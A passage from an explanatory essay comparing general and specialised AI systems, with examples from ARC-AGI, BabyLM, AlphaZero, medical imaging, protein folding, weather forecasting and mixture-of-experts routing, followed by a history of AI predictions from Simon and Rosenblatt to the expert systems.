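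The hierarchy therefore contributed little, and even the five points may partly come from the extra computation that the two modules use. The outer loop contributed much more, mostly during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher on a single pass than one trained without refinement. Wang and colleagues had also compared their system with a transformer and reported more than double its score, but they credited the improvement to the hierarchy and the adaptive loop together, and their comparison could not separate the two effects.

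Defenders of the brain-inspired approach could also claim credit for the loop, since Wang and colleagues cite the brain's feedback connections as its inspiration. But ARC Prize points out that the loop resembles the Universal Transformer, an earlier deep-learning design with a refinement loop and a learned stopping rule.

As further evidence, Wang and colleagues compared their model with the mouse cortex. They measured how many independent directions each module's activity varied in. After training, the slow module's figure was about three times the fast one's, while the corresponding ratio between higher and lower areas of the cortex is about 2.25. An untrained copy of the model showed no such difference, so training had produced it. They admit that the resemblance is a correlation, and the ablations suggest that a network without the two modules does almost as well.

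The system is also less general than "reasoning" implies. When it answers a puzzle, it receives the test grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, but not the puzzle's examples. It must have learned during training which rule goes with that code. This setup does not leak the answers, but the system cannot attempt a puzzle whose examples were not in its training data.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, went further in the autumn of 2025 and removed the hierarchy and the biological justification. Her Tiny Recursive Model is a single network with about 7 million weights that repeatedly revises its answer and a scratchpad of intermediate work. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and won ARC Prize's first paper award for 2025. Trained on 1,000 puzzles, it also solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudokus, compared with 55% for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.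 The near-perfect Sudoku results that Wang and colleagues reported came from training on 3.8 million puzzles.

The smaller model relies on some of the same aids. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that taking a vote over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added 10.75 points to the model's score, and that replacing the identifying code with a blank or random one reduced accuracy to zero. Large language models have since scored far higher than both systems on ARC-AGI-1, but the two networks still do remarkably well for their size. *Mela* (2026) restores a version of the hierarchy, on the grounds that the Tiny Recursive Model may not scale well.

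### Learning language from a child's supply of words

Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has tested how well language models can learn from about as many words as a child hears. Its organisers used estimates that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times what a child hears by the age of 12. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), entrants in the two main tracks may train on fewer than 100 million or fewer than 10 million words, and compete largely on grammar. A typical test checks whether a model gives a higher probability to "the dogs near the gate bark" than to "the dogs near the gate barks".

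Much of the gap on such tests was easy to close. In the first year, the best entries, built on an improved version of a 2018 language model called BERT, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. This result reflects what the tests measure more than the models' overall ability, since no model can learn organic chemistry or French law from 100 million words that do not mention them. But it does show that deep-learning models can learn grammar from far less text than developers usually give them.

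Imitating childhood has helped much less. Many entrants in 2023 tried curriculum learning, which presents simple material before hard material, as parents are thought to do, but most got little or no benefit. The next year the organisers offered a track with pictures as well as words, and no entry beat their baseline models. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) found that neither dialogue nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development was enough to produce a communicative model.

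The gains came from changes to the training task that were not based on findings about the brain. The 2024 winner learned both to predict the next word and to fill in words hidden in the middle of a sentence, so it got more practice from the same text. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the 2025 winner on the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, and as training went on it adapted which words it hid to focus on those it got wrong.

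The rules limit the amount of training text but not the amount of computation. Since 2025 entrants may go through their text up to ten times, so a model given 100 million words can train on a billion, counting repeats, whereas a child hears most sentences once. In 2024 the organisers found that entries which used more computation tended to score higher, even though everyone had the same amount of text. Sutton's lesson seems to hold even in a contest designed to reward learning from little data. Nearly all the entries have been in English. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) introduces a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, which will show whether the same methods work for languages with different grammar.

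## General models against specialised systems on the same tasks

Few comparisons between general models and specialised systems are as well controlled as the BabyLM contest. A fair comparison would test both systems on the same problems at about the same date, because a new general model may beat last year's specialist simply by being newer. It would also match their data and computation, or at least report the difference, and state whether the specialist is specialised through its training data, its architecture, or software that people have written around it.

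A model labelled as a specialist in a subject can be worse at it than a general model. In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model from Meta, with two models that other developers had tuned for physics and for chemistry. All three started from the same base model. The general model did better in every science subject, particularly physics and chemistry. The tuned models answered some questions that it got wrong, but these were spread about equally across all subjects, so training on a subject's material had not made either model a useful specialist.

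### Chess, shogi and Go

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, scored positions with a complicated formula that people wrote for chess. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, learned to judge positions and moves from human games and then from playing itself, but DeepMind had designed it for Go. AlphaZero used one algorithm for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), starting from the rules and random play.

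Its network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move (p) and an estimate of the final result (v), from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search then explores possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has seldom tried. The number of times it visits each move gives an improved set of probabilities (π). The program plays whole games against itself in this way, and when a game ends with result z, gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce

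(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty for large weights. The first term pulls the estimate towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's first impressions towards what the search found, so the next search starts from better ones.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) tested AlphaZero against a leading program in each of chess, shogi and Go. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It beat the shogi program Elmo 90–8, with two draws, and an earlier Go program, AlphaGo Zero, 60–40. Stockfish examined 70 million chess positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so AlphaZero's learned evaluation of positions made up for much less searching.

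The hardware in the first chess match was unequal. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's AI chips, while Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads and had one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, which critics thought too little. In a longer match published in *Science* in 2018, under conditions that suited Stockfish better, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, taking 57% of the points compared with 64% in the first match. AlphaZero's Go opponent had trained for only three days, far less than DeepMind's strongest Go programs.

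The book *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that a program can be both general and strong. This is true of the algorithm, which Silver and colleagues ran with almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. But they trained a separate network for each game, and each network could play only the game it was trained on.

Stockfish's developers later replaced its hand-written scoring formula with a small neural network but kept its fast, chess-specific search. In late 2026 it was the strongest chess engine on ordinary processors. Its history fits Goldfeder and colleagues' distinction between domain knowledge and domain specialisation, because much of the hand-written knowledge is gone but the program still only plays chess.

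Language models play far worse, though they have improved quickly. The benchmark *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested leading reasoning models against an engine set as low as 250 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) puts Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 on the scale that the website Lichess uses for fast games. It also introduces Queen, a chess model with 4 billion weights that explains its moves. The table adds two figures from the same work, as reported in Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026).

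| Player | Training | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Leela, the engine network inside Queen, playing alone | Chess only | 2987 |
| Median grandmaster | | 2730 |
| Queen | General text, then chess, with Leela attached | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 2071 |
| Queen with Leela removed | General text, then chess | 514 |

Queen's Elo rating is 496 points higher than Gemini's, which implies that Queen should score about 95% in a match between them. But such ratings depend heavily on the test. Others have rated the same Gemini model at around 1150, partly because language models lose track of the board and attempt illegal moves.

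Queen's rating is good evidence for specialised training but poor evidence about small language models, since Leela supplies most of the strength. The figure of 514 is also easy to misread, because Bhaskar and colleagues trained the language model to read Leela's signals and it was bound to do badly without them. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), a Llama model trained on chess, with no engine inside, reached an estimated 2630 against Stockfish. That scale differs from the Lichess one, but the result shows that an architecture designed for text can learn to play very well. General models are weaker at chess mainly because little of their training involves it.

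### Olympiad mathematics and contest programming

In July 2024 two specialised DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, attempted the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They solved four and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check them, and it solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model, which suggests extra points and lines, with a program that deduces what follows from the diagram. It solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

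A year later, general reasoning models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the two four-and-a-half-hour sessions allowed to contestants. In 2024, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them.

The general models therefore did better under stricter conditions, but they worked on different problems and had the benefit of another year's progress. Aristotle, a system that the start-up Harmonic built for proving theorems in Lean, matched their score in 2025 by solving five of the six problems, and all three systems failed on the sixth. Experts had to read and grade the general models' proofs, whereas a computer could check Aristotle's. Automatic checking matters more when a proof is long or nobody knows the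 answer in advance.

The distinction between general and specialised systems was also blurred. Google had given its general-purpose model a collection of good solutions to mathematical problems and some general hints about olympiad questions. Aristotle, the specialised system, used a large language model to plan its proofs informally before writing them in Lean.

OpenAI made a more direct comparison in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It started from o1, a general reasoning model with a rating of 1673 on Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Further training on programming produced a contest version, o1-ioi, which rated 1807. OpenAI's researchers then wrote a procedure that generated many candidate programs, grouped those that behaved alike on test inputs and chose which to submit. This raised the rating to 2214. OpenAI's next general model, o3, reached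 2724 without this procedure.

The two models also attempted problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. The contest version scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. It passed the gold-medal threshold of about 360 only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem. The o3 model scored 396 with the standard 50. It had also learned to do some of what the engineers had built by hand. For hard problems, it would write a slow but simple program and compare the answers with those of its faster one.

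OpenAI concluded that scaling up general reinforcement learning works better than strategies made by hand for a particular contest. Sutton would expect this result, but the experiment compares an older specialised model with a newer general one that had more training. It does not show how o3 would have performed with the specialised model's extra training and selection procedure. Specialisation added more than 500 points within the older generation, but that advantage lasted only until the next general model.

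### Medical images

Medicine offers a better-controlled test because several developers have trained general models further on medical material. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares general models with medical ones, in pairs that mostly share an architecture and are similar in size. It tests 18 models that handle both images and text, on 12 data sets of X-rays, tissue samples, skin photographs and eye scans.

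In some tests, models had to diagnose a disease from an image. A model's score was the probability that it rated a random image with the disease as more suspicious than a random one without it, so guessing gives 50%. In other tests, models answered yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions about an image, and Zhong and colleagues scored these answers by accuracy.

They also tried light fine-tuning. For diagnosis, they left the network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on the numbers it produced for each image. For question answering, they trained the connection between the image and text parts, plus a small set of added weights. The table gives the average difference in percentage points, where positive numbers mean the generalist did better.

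| Comparison | Diagnosis | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model fine-tuned | −4 (not significant) | −7 |
| Fine-tuned generalist against specialist as supplied, on kinds of image the specialist knows | +18 | +9 |
| Both fine-tuned, on kinds of image the specialist does not know | +5 (not significant) | +6 |

A hospital that wants to use a model without fine-tuning it should therefore consider a specialist, particularly for answering questions about familiar kinds of image. The case for a specialist is weaker if the hospital can fine-tune a model. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, fine-tuning raised the generalists' average diagnostic score from 50.4%, no better than guessing, to 84.5%, close to the best specialist's score.

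The comparison in the middle row is uneven, though it reflects a realistic choice for a hospital. The generalists had been trained on labelled examples of the task and the specialists had not. Zhong and colleagues do not report how the two compare after the same fine-tuning on tasks in the specialist's own field, where a specialist should be strongest. "Light" fine-tuning means that they changed little of the model, not that they used few examples. The chest X-ray collection has more than 223,000 training images. One set of eye photographs had only 364, and on it the fine-tuned generalists averaged 77.9% against 75.9% for the best specialist. But that test contained just 56 images, too few for a two-point difference to mean much.

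On the hardest set of medical questions, the fine-tuned generalists did worse than o3, a much larger general reasoning model with no special medical training. Zhong and colleagues also cite a study of medical text in which leading general models beat specialised clinical tools. Medical knowledge seems to matter less here than model size and reasoning ability, though none of these tests measures patient outcomes.

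### Proteins and weather

Goldfeder and colleagues call protein structure prediction the classic success of specialisation. AlphaFold 2 won the field's main contest in 2020 with a median accuracy score of about 92 out of 100. DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 known structures. Its architecture compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species, because positions that tend to change together across species probably touch in the folded protein. The network has about 93 million weights, less than a thousandth of the number in a large language model.

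But AlphaFold's rivals in that contest were also specialised systems. Its victory shows that deep learning suited the problem, but gives little evidence about whether a broader system with the same data would have done worse.

Zeming Lin and colleagues at Meta later trained a language model on protein sequences alone and attached a network that turned its output into structures. The result, ESMFold, did not need related sequences and was much faster than AlphaFold 2, but AlphaFold 2's specialised design still gave it an advantage in accuracy. In one set of tests, ESMFold's structures scored 0.83 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.88 for AlphaFold 2.

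The other comparison favours the more general system. AlphaFold 3, which Josh Abramson and colleagues described in 2024, also predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It placed small molecules correctly in about three-quarters of test cases. Vina, a standard program made only for that task, managed about half, even when given the protein's true structure. AlphaFold 3 improved on the earlier version even though DeepMind had removed some of the built-in geometry, but it still handles only molecules.

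Weather forecasting has followed a similar course. GraphCast, which Rémi Lam and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2023, was trained on 39 years of weather data. It was more accurate than Europe's leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one AI chip. In 2025 Cristian Bodnar and colleagues described Aurora, a larger model that Microsoft trained on many kinds of weather and climate data and then fine-tuned for particular jobs. It beat the systems forecasters were using for air pollution, ocean waves and the tracks of tropical cyclones. Although Aurora can do several kinds of forecasting, it is still specialised in weather and related environmental conditions.

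There is little sign that language models had closed either gap by late 2026. Part of the reason is the size of the input. GraphCast uses 227 measurements at each of about 1.04 million points around the globe, or 236 million numbers for a single moment. Written as text, they would take up hundreds of millions of tokens, far more than a language model can process at once. An engineer could add a network that compresses the data first, but that network would need training on weather data.

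A general model can also run a specialised model, such as AlphaFold or a weather model, as a tool and explain the result. A chemist who uses such an assistant may see one general system, even though the specialised model makes the prediction.

### How the surrounding software changes the score

The same problem of where a system begins and ends affects tests of general models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize reported two scores for it on the same day, each with a different harness. A harness is the software that passes a model its observations, carries out its actions and controls what the model can see of its earlier work. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats every developer's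 model alike. It scored 99.9% with ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, which let it use OpenAI's features for managing its context (the material a model can see at one time).

Managing the context matters because a long game produces a lot of material, and a model that loses its notes on the rules has to discover them again. The first score is the right one for comparing Astra with other models, and ARC Prize treats it that way. Buyers may care more about the second, since they can use a model with its developer's software.

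Whether 99.9% counts as a success for general AI depends on what that software does. If the same features help with any long task, they are part of a general system, much as paper and pencil are for a person. If they had suited these games in particular, they would resemble the procedure that OpenAI wrote for o1-ioi. In the extreme case, a harness that contained Stockfish would let almost any language model play superb chess without improving the model's own ability. Testing the system with and without these features on many unrelated tasks could help to distinguish general features from specialised ones.

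Some developers build a system from several different models. Marjanović and colleagues tested such combinations on hard science questions, using 23 models. They chose which models to include by accuracy, size or variety of answers, then combined them using a router that picked a model for each question, a majority vote, or another language model as judge. Adding models could only help if the system always picked the right answer whenever a model gave it. In practice, adding models nearly always made the results worse, and most combinations did worse than their best member.

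Asking one model repeatedly was more reliable. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts, the best model was right 29.4% of the time when it answered once and 32.2% when the answer was chosen by a vote over five attempts. This is a problem for proposals to reach general ability through a collection of specialists, since the collection depends on something choosing the right specialist for each task. It is less of a problem when the choice is easy, as when one request is about a protein and another is about the weather.

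### Mixture-of-experts routing

A mixture-of-experts model makes this kind of choice inside a single network. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all the weights in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces part of the layer with several smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Many leading language models work this way. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, describe the usual procedure:

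1. The token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, x. A small router multiplies it by a table of learned weights to give each expert a score.
2. The router turns the scores into probabilities. With four experts and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the probabilities are about 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%.
3. The layer keeps only the highest few, here the first two, and does not run the others.
4. It multiplies each chosen expert's output by its probability and adds the results: 0.64 × E₁(x) + 0.24 × E₂(x).
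5. The next layer, with its own router and experts, repeats the process.

Gradient descent trains the router and the experts together. Without a correction, the router tends to send nearly all tokens to a few experts, which then improve and receive even more. Developers usually prevent this by adding a term to the loss that rewards an even spread. The main benefit of the design is that developers can make a model much larger without a matching rise in computation per token, because the model may use only 2% to 15% of its weights for each token.

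Goldfeder and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models as evidence for specialisation, and the word "expert" suggests one network for medicine and another for law. Lasy and colleagues tested whether experts divide up this way in two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B. They used a second network to break the models' internal activity into thousands of recognisable features, such as a topic or a grammatical construction. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it and grouped them by meaning.

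In the deepest layer that the researchers tested in each model, an expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 groups for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE. They would fall into one group if every expert had a single subject, and into about 16.6 if features were assigned at random. An expert's features are therefore more closely related than they would be by chance, but they still cover about eleven unrelated subjects.

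Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, it makes sense to combine unrelated features in one expert, because features that rarely occur together can share it without interfering. Second, training batches often contain only a few subjects, so a router that has to spread each batch evenly must send text on one subject to many experts.

Other researchers have found that experts divide the work in ways that don't match academic subjects. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), experts in the deep layers mostly do small, precise jobs, such as closing a bracket in a mathematical formula, whatever the text is about. The survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that choosing experts once for a whole text tends to group them by topic, while choosing them for each token produces finer roles. The kind of specialisation therefore depends partly on how engineers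 set up the router.

Some models come closer to the popular picture. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DBES*, measured how unevenly models use their experts on each subject, with 0 meaning perfectly even use. On medical questions, one large Qwen model scored 0.99 and DeepSeek-R1 only 0.31. In *What Gets Activated* (2026), researchers changed how much weight a model gave to the experts it used most for a subject. A DeepSeek model scored 86.8% on mathematics when those experts were given more weight and 81.3% when they were given less. For a Qwen model, the difference was only about one point. Experts associated with a subject can thus improve a model's accuracy on it, but the model can keep most of that accuracy when they are given less weight.

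In 2021 Stephen Roller and colleagues at Facebook replaced the learned router with a fixed, arbitrary rule that assigned each word in the vocabulary to an expert. Their models performed as well as or better than comparable models with learned routers. Much of the benefit of using experts may therefore come from having more weights, and less from assigning work sensibly.

These findings support a weak version of the advocates' claim, that a large model works more efficiently when different inputs use different weights. They do not support the stronger claim, that developers should build separate systems, because the experts learn together from the same mixed data, share the rest of the network and are of little use alone. No engineer assigns their roles. To test the stronger claim, researchers would have to train a separate model for each subject, using the same total computation, and see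 whether those models together outperformed the mixture. Even if avoiding negative transfer were part of the reason for the division among experts, a single learning procedure would have produced that division.

### What makes a task suit a specialist

Across these cases, data matter most, and their source matters more than their amount. In chess, a program can generate as many examples as it needs. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions, and data from other subjects could add little. Where labelled examples are scarce, as with the 364 eye photographs, a model already trained on millions of other images has an advantage. Proteins fall between the two. Few structures were known by the standards of deep learning, but AlphaFold could also use huge collections of protein sequences, which are data about the same subject.

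Specialists also have an advantage when the input is hard to put into words. Language models learn a lot from human writing that helps with law, code and medical questions, but almost nothing that helps with air pressure measured at a million points. The specialists' advantage comes from the training data and input design, so it could shrink if developers trained general models on such measurements. Aurora and AlphaFold 3 suggest that the first broad systems in these fields will combine closely related kinds of data and won't need unrelated material such as novels and computer code.

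Exact scoring, often given as a reason to specialise, helps both specialised and general systems because they can practise without people to judge them. It was essential to AlphaZero and AlphaProof. General models have also improved fastest on problems with checkable answers, and in contest programming a general model overtook the specialised one. Exact scoring gives a specialised system a lasting advantage mainly when practice also takes few resources and the task has little in common with others, as in chess.

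The computation needed for each answer can favour a specialised model even when a general model is accurate enough. AlphaZero evaluated 80,000 positions a second. A language model that took one second per position would need 22 hours to evaluate that many. Search programs, weather forecasts with many variations and the screening of millions of molecules all need a small, fast model at their core, whereas a person asking an occasional question can wait. As with small models inside agents, the money saved on computation has to cover the cost of building and maintaining the specialised model.

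General models do best when requests vary, when people state them in ordinary language and when the task draws on many subjects. They also improve with each new generation without extra work by the customer. A company that builds a specialised model for this kind of task will probably have to rebuild or abandon it within a year or two. In weather forecasting, specialised models have so far faced more competition from better weather models than from general ones.

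## Predictions of which method would win, 1957 to 2012

Comparing today's systems does not show which methods will improve most, so researchers and funding agencies have to guess. They have done so publicly since the 1950s. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) describes a repeating cycle of confident predictions and heavy investment (an "AI spring") followed by disappointment and shrinking budgets (an "AI winter"). She attributes the cycle partly to how little anyone understands about intelligence.

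### How to grade a prediction

Old predictions are hard to grade. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) developed a method for doing so in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* and tried it on five well-known cases. They restated each prediction as a falsifiable claim, looked for unstated assumptions, and judged the reasoning by what people knew at the time. They relied on the original wording because people tend to remember their own predictions as better than they were.

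Their study of the inventor Ray Kurzweil shows why outsiders should grade predictions. In 1999 Kurzweil published a long list of predictions for 2009. Nine volunteers judged 42% of them true or weakly true, even allowing two extra years for them to come true. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him scores such as 102 out of 108.

Grading a prediction therefore requires a named forecaster, a definite event and a date. A dated prediction is right if the event happened by that date and wrong otherwise, even if it happened later. An undated prediction is wrong only if events contradict it. In a dispute about methods, it also matters whether the expected method produced the result.

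Armstrong and colleagues also drew on a database of 257 AI predictions made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. When dates after 2100 are excluded, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, so experts agreed with one another barely more than non-experts did. More than a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future, and predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern. This is what one would expect when forecasters get almost no feedback. The database covers when AI would arrive, not which method would produce it, but experts had no better feedback on methods.

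Expertise did not help in the most striking pair of cases. In 1955 four leading scientists, including Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, proposed a workshop at Dartmouth College. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. Armstrong and colleagues consider this a reasonable plan by the best-qualified people available, but the prediction was badly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, predicted in 1965 that AI's early successes would stall, partly because computers could not handle the ambiguity of ordinary language. He was right for several decades, though he also wrongly suggested that digital computers were near their limit.

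### Simon's ten years

In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk, written with Allen Newell, that made four predictions for the next ten years.

| Prediction | Position in 1967 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | The best program played like a modest club player | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | None had | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, open since the 1930s |
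| A computer will write music that critics value | Computers had composed, but few critics were impressed | Critics still disagree |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or descriptions of them | A minority were | Still a minority |

None of the four predictions had come true by 1967. Simon also wrongly expected that a computer would win at chess by using rules of thumb to choose a few promising moves, as people do, rather than by massive search.

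His confidence came from programs he had helped to write. The most ambitious was the General Problem Solver, which he, Newell and Cliff Shaw began in 1957. It compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference and looked for an action that would reduce it. If something prevented that action, removing the obstacle became a new goal. Newell and Simon gave the example of a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. If the car's battery is dead, the parent needs a new one, so the next goal is to reach a garage that has batteries.

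The program eventually handled eleven kinds of problem, including logic exercises and river-crossing puzzles. For each kind, however, people had to describe the objects, list the possible actions and state which actions reduced which differences. The number of possible plans also grew quickly with their length. With five possible actions at each step, there are about 30 billion 15-step plans. The program therefore did have a general part, but it was small, and much of the intelligence lay in the descriptions that people wrote.

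The failure did not make Simon more cautious. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but this prediction had also failed by 1985.

### The perceptron and its critics

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, backed the rival method, learning. His perceptron had a layer of fixed feature detectors connected to an output unit by adjustable weights. When it gave a wrong answer, a simple rule changed the weights. Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the weights would solve a problem, the rule would find one after a finite number of corrections.

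The United States Navy paid for the work and presented it to the press in July 1958. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the demonstration, in which a computer simulating a perceptron classified squares as being on the left or right of a field and was right 97 times out of 100. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine eventually to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious. Rosenblatt predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that translating speech instantly would take one further, difficult step.

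He gave no dates for these predictions, and they came true about half a century later, with neural networks that had many layers of adjustable weights. The machine of 1958 judged similarity by how much two shapes overlapped, so it could not have told triangles from squares of the same size placed at random, as Rosenblatt acknowledged in print. The newspaper also reported one dated prediction, that a perceptron able to read and write would be ready in about a year. The machine that Rosenblatt's team built could learn to recognise letters, but it could not read.

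Minsky, who had been at school with Rosenblatt, argued with him at conferences for years. In 1969 Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that there were things such machines could not do. In the simplest example, a unit must fire only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The unit fires when the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ, where each input x is 0 or 1. It must fire for each input alone, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so θ ≥ 0. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

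An extra "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It fires only when both inputs are on, and it then subtracts 2 from the total. Researchers had known this since at least 1961, but they did not know how to train the weights leading into hidden units. Rosenblatt had listed this among his unsolved problems in 1962.

Minsky and Papert's theorems were correct, but they applied only to machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Their view that the extension to networks with more layers was "sterile" was an "intuitive judgement", which they invited others to test. That judgement was wrong as a prediction, though they had hedged it and given no date. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train hidden units to find useful features.

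Textbooks came to include a much stronger version, in which the book had proved neural networks hopeless and so ended research on them. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that this account owed more to the success of symbolic AI, the rival approach, which applies explicit rules to symbols, than to what the book had proved. Papert (1988) himself called the usual history a "romantic story" with echoes of a fairy tale.

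The chronology supports them. Two of the three leading American groups had given up before the book appeared. The team at the Stanford Research Institute lost its funding in 1966 and turned to a robot controlled by symbolic AI. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University applied its learning rule to antennas and telephone lines, with considerable success. Rosenblatt carried on but could not raise enough money for the large machine he wanted. The Navy's research office gave grants of about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA, the defence agency that could spend millions, backed symbolic AI. Minsky told Olazaran that he and Papert had worried about perceptron researchers seeking money for bigger machines.

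Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied to *Perceptrons* in 1970. One of the book's main examples of a task that perceptrons failed at was deciding whether a complicated drawing is all in one piece. The cover showed two such drawings, and Block pointed out that people could hardly tell by looking which of them was connected. A machine meant to imitate human vision could therefore fail this test without being a bad imitation. He also complained that the book treated a first step as the finished design.

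Olazaran goes beyond what the chronology requires when he argues that a theory's technical superiority results from winning a controversy and so cannot explain the win. This is persuasive for networks with several layers, since nobody had proved anything decisive about them. It is less persuasive for the decline as a whole, because more allies would not have given Rosenblatt a way to train hidden units. Marshall Yovits, Rosenblatt's funder at the Navy, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time.

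The winning side also kept making predictions. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. The prediction was wrong, but Minsky denied having said it, and it is unclear whether he did.

### Betting on knowledge

By the 1970s many researchers had concluded that general methods such as Simon's were too weak. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University argued that a program's power comes mainly from the knowledge it contains about its subject. He and his colleagues built expert systems, which apply hundreds or thousands of "if–then" rules collected from specialists.

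Early expert systems performed well. MYCIN, a program with about 500 rules, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In a 1979 test on ten cases of meningitis, outside experts approved of 65% of its recommendations, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for individual Stanford specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation saved tens of millions of dollars a year by using another expert system, XCON, to check customers' orders.

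These systems could not account for anything outside their rules. John McCarthy, another of the Dartmouth organisers, pointed out that MYCIN would treat cholera with two weeks of an antibiotic. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient might already have died of dehydration, which MYCIN had no rules for. Their rules also needed constant revision. Digital had to update XCON as its products changed, and each new rule could interfere with old ones.

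Japan's government made the largest bet. Its Fifth Generation project, launched in 1982, was to spend ten years developing computers that reasoned by logic over large stores of knowledge and could converse, translate and interpret pictures. The hardware was meant to perform 100 million to a billion logical steps a second. In 1983 Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing because of the project.

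The project ended in 1992 after spending roughly $400 million. Its machines had reached the lower end of the speed target, but they could not hold a conversation or do the other things meant to make them useful, and few companies wanted them. Ordinary processors were by then so fast that special machines for logic offered little advantage. Both the project's main prediction and the warning to America were wrong.

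Douglas Lenat concluded instead that expert systems like MYCIN failed because they lacked common sense, and that people would have to write it in. In 1984 he began Cyc, a store of everyday facts, such as the fact that a person who dies stays dead. In 1990 he and his colleagues hoped that by the mid-1990s Cyc would know enough to learn mostly by reading, but it did not, and staff were still adding knowledge by hand decades later. By Lenat's death in 2023, Cyc held tens of millions of facts and rules. Companies found uses for it, but language models acquired a much wider range of everyday knowledge from text.

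Sutton's bitter lesson fits this history well, although expert systems had some successes. Tax software still runs on hand-written rules, because tax law consists of rules that are already written. Feigenbaum was right that knowledge matters, but his approach struggled because it depended on specialists' time, which did not get cheaper every year as computing did.

### The wager of 1995

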